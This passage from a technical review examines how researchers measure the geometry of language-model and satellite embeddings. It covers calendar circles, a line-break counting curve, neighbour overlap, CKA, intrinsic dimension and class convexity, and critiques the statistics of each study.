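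One remedy is to list the candidate distances in advance and score them on new data. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared seven, including a line, a logarithmic line, a circle and a set of equidistant clusters. For each candidate, they used half of the examples to fit a projection into three dimensions whose straight-line distances came as close as possible to the candidate's. They then calculated the stress on the other half:

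stress = Σ (projected distance − assumed distance)² / Σ (assumed distance)²

A stress of 0 is a perfect fit. They preferred a shape only if it had the best average score and its scores differed significantly from those of every alternative in repeated tests on held-out data.

The method found circles, lines and clusters for different kinds of time expression, and the shapes were similar across models. However, the candidate shapes often had close scores, so a good fit for one shape is weak evidence unless the others fit clearly worse. The best shape may also not be among the candidates.

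### Circles of weekdays and months

Modell and colleagues took the years from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues had searched for such shapes without specifying the concept. Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. Weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle in GPT-2, as did weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

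They also scored each group on how hard it was to split into simpler, independent parts. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three they had already identified by eye ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They could not tell whether the other high-scoring groups had no clear meaning or one they had failed to recognise. An automatic search can thus suggest where to look, but they recognised the circles because they already knew the calendar.

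The circles are also less regular than they look in two dimensions. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's representations of the weekdays and months in three dimensions, the curves rose and fell along the third.

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They then moved the activation of the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The model therefore uses the position on the circle to determine which day the question is about. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

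Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days or months the way it adds ordinary numbers, rather than by rotating around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into a plain addition problem, the model usually answered 14 or 114, and never a month. The model combined the two inputs at layer 18, but they could not reliably detect the circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' result, because a model can read the starting month from a circle and then calculate without it.

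Finding the seven weekdays on a circle also doesn't show whether the positions between them represent times. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a weekday towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, which suggested a continuous cycle of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this with sentences that combined 22 clock hours with the seven weekdays. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Within the plane, the hour moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

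They then looked for natural text that might fill the gaps, using about 33,000 web page excerpts that each ended in a weekday. At first, the points for each day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. To separate the effect of the weekday from that of the context, they replaced the final day of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. Steering at an early layer likewise changed the model's behaviour in steps instead of smoothly.

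With a hundred sentences per day and k = 10, the graph used to measure distances would probably fall into seven separate pieces, one per day. A larger k would connect them, and the shortest paths might then visit the days in the correct order, but most of their length would come from crossing gaps that contain hardly any text. This may be less of a problem for colours, which have intermediate values where weekdays have none, but Gupta and colleagues leave colours for future work. The original scatter is a more general problem, because they could remove it only by knowing exactly which word to swap.

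### A curve that counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account of how a model builds and uses a curve in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it must count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the line width and judge whether the next word will fit.

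Averaging the activations at layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150 gave points along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count from activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, which alone might suggest a straight line. Ten directions in a learned dictionary each responded to a stretch of the curve, and the stretches grew longer at higher counts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this local tiling and contrasts it with a small group of directions whose span contains the whole curve.

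Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise. On a straight line, 150 counts would be either too close together to distinguish or spread over an enormous range of vector lengths. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart at a moderate vector length, but it also makes cosine similarity misleading. As the gap between two counts grows, their cosine similarity falls below zero and then rises above it again, so a distant count can seem more similar than a nearer one.

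Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, build this curve together. Each of the important heads in the first layer attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. It roughly estimates the character count by assuming about four characters per token and correcting for unusually long or short ones. A single head's output lies almost on a straight line, but because the heads switch at different points, their outputs add up to a curve. Five of these heads predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the next layer raised it to 0.97.

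Another set of attention heads compares the character count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. Their weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. This rotation raises the cosine similarity of the best-matching vectors from about 0.25 to almost 1. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the end of the line is near. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of how many characters remain on the line.

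Two interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional subspace, predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also took a prompt with 42 characters on the current line and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Making this replacement in only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model started a new line.

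Changing the text also disrupted the count, without directly editing the activations. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, diverted the attention of some of the counting heads and made the model less likely to break the line, although the line's length was unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues verified the shape of a curve and its role in the model, but they did not test neighbour graphs. They knew the count for every token, so they could average over thousands of contexts and join the averages in order. They say their first attempts with probes went badly because they did not know which quantities to look for, and that the approach becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to describe with a number.

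### Planted shapes and graphs

Artificial data allow a direct test of how well a graph recovers distances. *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of how models represent personas, tested its method on 5,000 points from the Swiss roll with k = 10. Estimated and true distances had a rank correlation of 0.94 with little noise and 0.89 with three times as much. These are good results, but the test was easy because the Swiss roll is only a two-dimensional sheet. The personas had an intrinsic dimension of about 20, and *PersonaManifold* predicts lower accuracy for them. It argues that the distances are still good enough because they work well in later tasks, which is indirect evidence.

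*Atlas-based Manifold Representations for Interpretable Riemannian Machine Learning* (2025) used small patches of natural images, which are known to lie near a Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side. Isomap preserved distances along this surface "very poorly". Part of the reason may be that Isomap had to represent the surface in two dimensions, where a Klein bottle does not fit. If so, the result is stronger evidence against flat maps than against neighbour graphs.

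Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, build a more realistic test from generated images of simple objects, varying properties such as position, size and rotation in small regular steps. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but the set of images has an intrinsic dimension of only three or four. They can calculate curvature accurately because they know which images are neighbours on the grid. General-purpose methods, which have to infer the neighbours from the images, are unreliable or hard to apply even on this data.

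Researchers can also plant a structure inside a language model. In *ICLR* (2025), a paper on in-context learning of representations, the prompt arranged words in an arbitrary graph, such as a 4 × 4 grid or a ring of ten, which the model had to infer from the order of the words. The experimenters then took the average activation x of each word and calculated the Dirichlet energy, which adds up squared distances over the links of the planted graph:

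energy = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

As the prompt grew longer, the energy fell and the model got better at naming words that were neighbours in the graph. The energy would also fall if all the activations moved closer together. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, the correlation between distances in the graph and distances between activations. Both measures generally improved with longer prompts, but for some combinations of model and graph the structure appeared early and then deteriorated.

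These experiments test whether activations come to resemble a graph the researcher already has. Building a neighbour graph from the activations is harder because the researcher must discover the links, and none of these results shows how often that succeeds.

### Concepts without an agreed distance

Honesty, emotion and persona have no known true shape to compare against, so they can't be tested this way. Modell and colleagues say that for emotions it is hard even to propose a starting distance. Fear and anger might be neighbours because both are unpleasant, or far apart because they lead to different actions. Honesty could be a single scale, several scales, or a set of separate kinds of deception.

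The successes with years and dates show that a model can arrange a concept in an orderly way and that a neighbour graph can recover the arrangement. But in each case, the researchers used what they already knew about the concept to choose the inputs, check whether a projection had kept the right dimensions, and identify links that looked wrong. Someone who studies honesty and keeps adjusting the projection until the result looks sensible has no independent way to detect a mistake. If no sensible shape appears, the embeddings may lack one, or the assumed distance may be wrong.

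Order is easier to test than distance. Several people can rank sentences by honesty without agreeing on how far apart they are, and a researcher can check whether positions along the graph predict the ranking of new sentences. The test assumes that honesty forms a single scale. For personas, which vary in many ways at once, people could judge which of two is more similar to a third. These judgements would also help researchers choose between candidate distance measures before measuring any paths.

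Known concepts can serve as a control. A researcher could test dates or years with the same model, layer, sample size and linking rule as the sentences about honesty. If the method fails to recover the known shape of the dates or years, a negative result for honesty means little. Recovering it would rule out some basic faults, but a one-dimensional cycle is much easier to sample than a concept with 20 dimensions. Synthetic data with a known shape and the same intrinsic dimension and noise as the embeddings would match the honesty test more closely.

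## Measurements of neighbourhoods in trained models

A researcher can check whether neighbouring embeddings have something in common, even if people disagree about how far apart two kinds of honesty are. The check only requires independent information about each input. Satellite data are convenient because measurements of rainfall, temperature and elevation exist for every place.

### Retrieval and arithmetic on satellite embeddings

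AlphaEarth, a Google model, turns a year of satellite observations of a place into an embedding of 64 numbers. In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) studied about 12.1 million of these embeddings, each paired with 26 environmental variables. The embeddings cover the continental United States from 2017 to 2023, on a grid with points about 2.75 km apart.

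They tested three kinds of vector arithmetic.

1. A targeted shift tries to change one property, for example by making a place wetter. For each of 500 locations, they found the principal component that correlated best with the property among the 100 nearest neighbours. They moved the embedding 0.5 to 2 standard deviations along it and looked up the nearest real embedding.
2. A property transfer tries to give one place the rainfall of another by swapping the components related to rainfall.
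3. An analogy takes two places that differ mainly in one property and adds the offset between them to a third place.

All three worked poorly. In the targeted shifts, directions calculated from the whole country did barely better than random ones. Local directions did somewhat better but also changed properties that should have stayed the same. Linear probes predicted the properties well (R² from 0.84 to 0.98 for probes trained on the whole country) but did not help. A shift of one standard deviation along a probe's direction changed the property by only 0.007 standard deviations, compared with 0.073 for the principal components.

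Retrieval, which looks up a place's nearest neighbours, gave better results. For each of 10,000 locations, Rahman and colleagues found the 10 nearest embeddings and calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of each environmental variable among them. They averaged these coefficients to score each location, and a low score means that the neighbours are physically similar. Regional averages ranged from 0.144 in the Great Plains to 0.218 in the Pacific Northwest, where rainfall and vegetation change over short distances.

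They attribute the contrast to curvature. If the direction of "wetter" changes from place to place, an offset that works in one region fails in another, whereas retrieval only needs nearby points to be similar. As evidence, they compared probes trained on 100 neighbours with probes trained on the whole country. The cosine between the local and national directions was 0.14 for precipitation, 0.21 for temperature and 0.36 for elevation, compared with about 0.10 for random directions. They also offer a milder interpretation, that local probes capture local conditions that need not hold elsewhere.

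The targeted shifts may have failed for the simpler reason that they were too short. Near any one point, the embeddings vary in about ten independent directions. If the 100 nearest neighbours fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius R evenly, one standard deviation along any direction is 0.29R, but the nearest neighbour is typically 0.63R away. The real embedding closest to the shifted point is then usually the starting point itself, unless the search excludes it. Even a shift of two standard deviations, or 0.58R, is barely enough to reach another point. Linzen found the same problem in word analogies, and it would occur even in a perfectly flat space. This problem does not explain the failed analogies, which can involve much longer offsets.

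The retrieval scores also need a baseline, such as the score of ten nearby places on the map. Each location has seven embeddings, one per year, so up to six of its ten neighbours could be the same place in other years unless the search excludes them. The coefficient of variation depends on where the scale has its zero. Ten places with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C have a coefficient of 0.2 in degrees Celsius but 0.007 in kelvins.

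### Neighbourhood retention and benchmark scores

When inputs come in pairs, such as a sentence and its translation, one can compare the two members' lists of neighbours without any labels. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) call this measure neighbourhood retention. For each pair, they divide the number of neighbours that appear in both lists by the number of different neighbours in either list. Two lists of ten that share five neighbours contain 15 different ones, so they score 0.33.

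They calculated retention with k = 10 for 25 embedding models and compared the models' ranking with their ranking on the corresponding benchmark task.

| Dataset | Members of a pair | Number of pairs | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCChallenge | Question and answer | 937 | 0.89 |
| Tatoeba | English sentence and translation (10 languages) | 5,000 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| WebFAQ | Question and answer (13 languages) | 5,000 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
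| SummEval | Document and summary | 80 | 0.64 |
| RTE3 | Statement and contradiction (4 languages) | 90 | −0.23 to 0.39 |

The WebFAQ figures come from only 18 of the models. English is the outlier in these figures, and every other language has a correlation of at least 0.86. Myntti and colleagues chose k = 10 after trying several values, all of which supported the same conclusions.

The high correlations come partly from how the two measures are defined. A model scores well on a translation benchmark by placing each sentence next to its translation, and two embeddings in nearly the same place have nearly the same neighbours. Models trained only on English are also likely to do badly on both measures. Retention would be a more useful predictor if its value on one dataset forecast a model's score on a different one.

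The measure fails on RTE3, where the paired statements contradict each other. A model that is good at recognising contradictions would not necessarily give both statements the same neighbours. A linear measure did better on this dataset. Myntti and colleagues split the embeddings into statistically independent components and measured how far the difference between paired texts was concentrated in a few of them. This concentration had a correlation of 0.71 with the benchmark score in French and 0.65 in Italian. On SummEval, retention did better, with a correlation of 0.64 against 0.18 for the linear measure.

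### Neighbour overlap after reasoning training

Researchers can also use overlap to compare two models on the same inputs. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They used identical training to turn these models and their predecessors into embedding models. Across three benchmarks, no reasoning model's score differed from its predecessor's by more than 0.67 points.

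To find out whether the activations had changed, they ran both members of a pair on the same written reasoning and compared the activations of every token at every layer. Their local measure was the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, scored in the same way as retention. Their global measure was linear CKA (centred kernel alignment):

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

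where A and B are the tables of dot products between all pairs of inputs in the two models, after centring. CKA is 1 if the two clouds differ only by a rotation, a shift and a change of scale.

CKA between a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning stayed high, but the average neighbour overlap was 0.48 with k = 10. Turning both versions into embedding models brought CKA even closer to 1, while the overlap was 0.47. CKA dropped for another pair, whose second model had learned from examples of written reasoning, and the overlap was only 0.07. Chan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the global shape of the data but irreversibly reorganises its neighbourhoods.

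The contrast between the two kinds of training is clear, but "reorganises" may be too strong. An overlap of 0.48 means that the two models share about 6.5 of 10 neighbours, and an overlap of 0.07 means about 1.3. When many points are almost equally far away, slight changes can swap the ninth neighbour for the eleventh. Measuring the overlap between two training runs that differ only in random seed would show how much of the lost overlap is due to such swaps. CKA is much less sensitive to them because high-variance directions dominate it.

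### Agreement between different models after null baselines

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different models become more alike as the models improve, even when one processes images and the other text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that similarity scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common.

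They identify two causes. First, the value of CKA for unrelated data grows with the number of coordinates relative to the number of inputs, so wider models score higher. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem. If two models are unrelated, each neighbour on one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the other, whatever the number of coordinates. For 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the expected share of common neighbours is about 1%. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

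Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling which text belongs to which image. After each shuffle, they search all layers again for the best match, which gives a distribution of scores for unrelated data. If c is the value that only 5% of these scores exceed, the calibrated score is

calibrated score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c)

or 0 if the observed score is below c. An observed score of 0.30 with c = 0.20 becomes 0.125.

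They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 images with matching text. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration but only 0.45 afterwards. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

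*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes two differences, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. The minimum spanning tree of a cloud is the n − 1 links that connect all n points with the smallest total length, and the measure is the share of these links that two models have in common. This score survived calibration for all 204 combinations and generally rose with model size, much like neighbour overlap.

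However, much of the tree is local. It always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This probably explains part of the 0.97 rank correlation that You and colleagues report between their two measures.

They then added distances to both measures by giving each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log(D₁/D₂)| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in that model. A small τ demands close agreement. With τ = 1, the local measure kept 86% of its original value. It kept 39% with τ = 0.1, and 6% with τ = 0.01. The global measure fell at a similar rate, and the rise with model size flattened in both.

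At τ = 0.01, a link whose lengths differ by 5% gets almost no credit, so the drop to 6% doesn't necessarily mean that the lengths differ greatly. If the differences in log distance follow an exponential distribution, an average difference of 0.16 closely reproduces all three local figures. The lengths of shared links would then typically differ by about 17%. It is unclear whether this is good agreement, because in a high-dimensional space all the distances in a cloud of points may vary by no more than this.

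These results give more support to geometric measures that depend on which points are linked than to those that depend on lengths. High coherence in one model has some chance of recurring in another, but we can't assume the same of stretch without measuring it again. Neither study shows that two models have the same neighbour graph, because agreement can be above chance and still far from complete.

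### Local intrinsic dimension

The distances to a point's neighbours also show how many independent directions the data have near that point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point quadruples the number of neighbours. In d dimensions, it multiplies the number by 2ᵈ. Levina and Bickel turned this into an estimator in 2004, which Rahman and colleagues applied to AlphaEarth:

d̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(r_k / r_j) ]⁻¹

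where r_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1.

On a sheet evenly covered with points, the distance to the j-th neighbour grows roughly as √j, so the five nearest neighbours might be at distances 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 and 2.24. Dividing the fifth distance by each of the other four and taking logarithms gives 0.80, 0.46, 0.26 and 0.11. Their average is 0.41, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.41, or about 2.5. In ten dimensions, the distances would be 1, 1.07, 1.12, 1.15 and 1.17, and the estimate would be 12.3.

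Both estimates are too high because k is small. For evenly spread points, the formula overestimates the dimension by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2) on average, which is 33% for k = 5, 6% for k = 20 and 1% for k = 100. A related estimator, TwoNN, uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, but it largely avoids this bias by averaging log(r₂/r₁) over many points before taking the inverse.

Too few points cause a larger error in the opposite direction. When 2,000 points fill a 20-dimensional cube, a typical point's ten nearest neighbours are so far away that its neighbourhood extends past the edges, where there are no points to count. The count therefore grows more slowly with distance than it should. If we define distance as the largest difference in any coordinate, which simplifies the calculation, the estimate tends towards about 14 instead of 20, apart from the bias due to small k. With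 two million points, it would still be about 16.

For AlphaEarth, Rahman and colleagues estimated an average local dimension of 10.4 with k = 20 and 9.3 with k = 100. The bias due to small k accounts for about two-fifths of the difference. They compared the first value with the effective number of dimensions of the whole cloud, which is 13.3 when calculated from its variances. In their view, the two numbers should be equal for a flat manifold, so they conclude that the data are "genuinely curved". But even a flat 13-dimensional cube would give an estimate of only about 11 with 200,000 points, the number of embeddings they used. Flat pieces that point in different directions could also produce the same gap.

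The estimates also varied between locations, with a standard deviation of 3.6. They were highest at mountain fronts and transitions between types of vegetation, and lowest in the Great Plains. With k = 20, a single estimate of 10.4 has a standard deviation of about 2.5 from chance alone, so roughly half of the variance between locations may be noise. Regional averages cancel most of this noise, so the regional pattern is more reliable than the estimate for any one location.

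Local dimension had limited practical value when Rahman and colleagues tested whether it could predict where retrieval is unreliable. Its rank correlation with the spread of the environmental variables among neighbours was 0.27, compared with 0.48 for the average distance to the neighbours, which is simpler to calculate. A linear model with both measures and three other geometric features explained 32% of the variation.

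They then gave an AI agent tools that reported the local dimension and the predicted reliability of retrieval, and had another model grade its answers to environmental questions from 1 to 5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average grade was 3.79 with these tools and 3.91 without them. With Claude Opus 4.6, which answered only 36 questions, it was 3.85 with the tools and 3.78 without them, a difference within the noise. Retrieval itself helped much more, since Sonnet scored 3.03 without any tools.

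### Testing whether token embeddings form a manifold

An estimate of local dimension assumes that there is a single dimension to estimate. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, test this assumption on the input tables of four open language models, which hold one vector per token. For each token, they count the other tokens within a distance r. On a d-dimensional manifold, this number is roughly proportional to rᵈ when r is small, so

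log N(r) ≈ constant + d · log r

and a plot of log N(r) against log r is a straight line with slope d. If a token has 10 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 40 within 2, the slope is 2. If it has 640 within 4, the slope has risen to 4. A statistically significant change in slope leads them to reject the hypothesis that the token's surroundings form a manifold without sharp bends.

They also test the looser "fiber bundle" hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows. A thick cable fits this hypothesis because it is three-dimensional up close but resembles a line from further away. A rise in slope contradicts this hypothesis too.

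| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fiber bundle (smaller / larger radius) | Median slope (smaller / larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

Many of the exceptional tokens are word fragments or can only begin a word. Some that contradict the looser hypothesis have several meanings or grammatical roles. For example, "monitor" can be a noun or a verb. Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may cause the irregularities.

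Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test, but one genuine exception is enough to refute the claim that all tokens lie on a single smooth manifold. The significance threshold was also 0.001, so without a correction for the number of tokens, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each in Llemma and Mistral, fairly close to the observed numbers. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest p-value for each model is below one in a million. The strongest rejections are therefore hard to explain by chance, but the totals are less informative.

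They also cite the large variation in slope as evidence against a manifold, since a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. The sparse sample is a concern here. A slope of 4,096, the median for Llemma at the smaller radius, means the number of neighbours grows tenfold when the radius grows by 0.06%. Nearly equal distances between points would produce such a slope, whatever shape the points came from. Uneven density can also change the slope, even on a flat sheet, because a dense cluster some distance away adds many neighbours at once.

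Robinson and colleagues also acknowledge that the test applies only to radii that are small compared with the manifold's bends. They estimated the largest suitable radius by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If the true limit is smaller, a rejection may indicate a sharply curved manifold instead of no manifold. Either case is bad for path measures, and they warn that geodesic distances between tokens may be very unstable and unrelated to meaning.

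They predict that prompts with irregular tokens will lead to less stable responses, but leave the experiments to future work. Their theorem gives conditions under which irregularities in the input table persist in the output of typical transformers. When the dimensions are estimated at smaller radii, Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions, but GPT-2 and Llemma don't. The measurements cover only the input table, so they don't show whether activations in later layers form a manifold.

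### Data in pieces of different dimension

Data that fail the test for a single smooth manifold may still consist of several smooth pieces with different dimensions, like a sheet with threads attached. Around a point on a thread near the sheet, the number of neighbours grows as it would on a line until the radius reaches the sheet, and then as it would on a surface. The slope rises from 1 towards 2, so the test would reject both hypotheses even though the sheet and the thread are each smooth.

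McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, rely on this idea to choose training problems for language models. They cite earlier findings that density and intrinsic dimension differ between regions of a model's representation space. Their method repeatedly divides the embeddings of the problems into smaller clusters. It stops dividing a cluster when TwoNN gives a low dimension and the cluster's neighbour graph is connected, or when it finds no further subclusters of sufficient size. They do not test whether the resulting clusters are real, and one could also cut a single curved sheet into patches that pass the same dimension and connectivity checks.

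Coherence and neighbour overlap require only a distance and a list of neighbours, so they can be used whether the embeddings form one manifold, several pieces or none. AlphaEarth's neighbours, for example, can have similar climates in any of these cases. Local dimension remains meaningful inside a piece, but an average over pieces can mislead. If half of the points lie on a two-dimensional sheet and half in a ten-dimensional region, the average dimension is 6, which is wrong for both halves.

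Graph distance, stretch, containment and walks are also still defined, because they are properties of the graph, but their interpretation changes where pieces meet. The theorem on graph distances assumes a smooth manifold, so it can support a length measured within a piece but not necessarily one measured across a join. If two pieces do not touch, the length of a route between them depends mostly on the gap, as with the weekday clusters. Claims about curvature, or about an isometry between a concept and its embeddings, also need a smooth manifold, so they can apply only within each piece.

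A researcher who suspects that the embeddings form separate pieces can calculate each measure first within the pieces and then between them, and report how many links connect each pair. A shortest path between two pieces is better supported when hundreds of links connect them than when only one does.

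## Measurements of paths within and between groups of embeddings

A path between two distant members of a group shows what lies between them, which a list of neighbours does not. Tětková and colleagues followed such paths within classes of images, sounds and texts. Zhao followed them within and between groups of sentences about states of mind. Both studies are observational, so they can show how embeddings are arranged but not whether a model depends on the arrangement.

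### Two tests of whether a class is convex

The first study starts from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that natural concepts form convex regions in a space of similarities, so that any shade between two shades of red is also red. Convexity would help people to generalise, because they could assume that anything between two known examples of a concept also belongs to it.

Tětková and colleagues tested this idea on five models pretrained on unlabelled data, and on the same models after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples of a task). They trained one linear layer on top of each pretrained model to predict classes, and used the predicted classes to label the inputs at every layer.

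| Data | Classes | Accuracy before / after fine-tuning | Containment with random labels (pretrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 47% / 84% | 0.13% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 60% / 69% | 5.1% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 64% / 99.9% | 9.2% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 85% / 94% | 12.7% |
| Wrist movements | 4 | 72% / 77% | 25.1% |

Their first test, which they call graph convexity, is containment on a neighbour graph with k = 10. For the second, Euclidean convexity, they took the activations of two inputs from the same predicted class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, and fed each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of these points that the model assigns to that class.

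### How a class can pass one test and fail the other

Points 1, 2, 9 and 10 of the ten-point arc had a containment of only 0.33 with k = 2, because routes between the two ends ran through the other six points. However, a single straight line separates these four points from the other six. If a model assigns everything on one side of that line to the group, the region contains every straight line between two members, and the second test gives a perfect score. The model assigns the middle of the region to the group even though no points lie there.

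The circle of months can show the opposite. Suppose that all twelve months belong to one class, and that the model assigns everything within 0.5 of the centre to a second class, whose members form a tight cluster there. With k = 2, the shortest routes between months follow the circle, so containment is 1. The straight line from January to July passes through the centre, and half of its length lies in the second class, so this pair scores about 0.5.

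At the last layer, the straight-line score must be perfect. The model calculates one score per class, each a linear function of the activation, and chooses the class with the highest score. At any point on a line between two activations, each class's score is a weighted average of its scores at the two ends. So if class A scores higher than class B at both ends, it also scores higher everywhere between them. This holds for any model with such a final layer, even an untrained one.

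### Results by layer and type of data

Containment has no such guarantee, and it was often below 100% in the last layer. For blood cells, Tětková and colleagues measured 78.4% in the pretrained model and 98.9% after fine-tuning. For wrist movements, neither model reached 100%, probably because the classes consisted of several disconnected parts. For newsgroup posts, the researchers suggest that some paths pass through closely related topics.

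The two scores also changed differently from layer to layer. In the pretrained text model, containment stayed roughly constant, while the straight-line score rose sharply in the second half of the network. In the pretrained movement model, both rose, and the straight-line score went from about 80% to the guaranteed 100%. Across all classes, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57. Fine-tuning generally raised both, which is unsurprising because it trains the model to separate the classes.

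Every containment score was well above its random-label baseline, so the arrangement of the embeddings is related to the classes. This is only weak evidence of convexity, because random labels scatter a class over the whole space, while any compact cluster will contain most of the routes between its members. With 50 images in a class and k = 10, many pairs are directly linked and automatically score 1. A more informative comparison would use artificial groups, each containing a random image and its 49 nearest neighbours. If real classes scored as high as these groups, they would be about as convex as compact clusters.

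The baseline also doesn't apply to the straight-line test. Points near either end of a line usually keep the class of that end, so even a badly shaped class would score well above 25% in the movement data.

### Convexity and later accuracy

Tětková and colleagues released the study in May 2023 and revised it that October. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, Jensen (2025) announced its publication in *Nature Communications* and summarised the main result as "the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn".

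The measured relationship is weaker than this wording implies. In the 2023 version, a class's containment before fine-tuning correlated with its recall afterwards (the share of its members that the model correctly classifies) at 0.22 ± 0.06. The straight-line score correlated with recall at 0.24 ± 0.06, so paths that follow the data predicted recall no better than straight lines did. Intervals this narrow require about a thousand classes, so nearly all the classes must have been classes of photographs.

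The supplement to the published version gives a correlation of 0.265 between convexity and accuracy for the 1,000 photograph classes. Convexity therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in accuracy, and using it to predict accuracy reduces the typical error by less than 4%. Tětková and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each type of data.

| Data | Classes | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
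| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.072 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 0.121 |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 0.008 |
| Blood cells | 8 | 0.183 |
| Wrist movements | 4 | 0.690 |
| All types, with only 50 photograph classes | – | 0.268 |

They call only the combined fit significant, but that fit mixes differences between classes with differences between types of data. If one type has both higher convexity and higher recall than another, a correlation appears in the combined data even if convexity does not predict recall within either type.

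The significance test also seems too weak for the question. The reported values match a test that compares the spread of the errors with and without the fitted line. The usual test, of whether the line's slope differs from zero, would make the result for photographs highly significant because it uses 1,000 classes. The results for the other four types would be inconclusive. The relationship is therefore probably real for photographs, although small.

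A correlation between a class's convexity in a pretrained model and its accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show that convexity *causes* better learning. The pretrained model may already recognise some classes well, and those classes could be both more convex at the start and easier to fine-tune. Tětková and colleagues compared convexity with three estimates of intrinsic dimension, whose correlations with later accuracy were all below 0.09. Comparing convexity with the pretrained model's recall for each class would be a stricter test.

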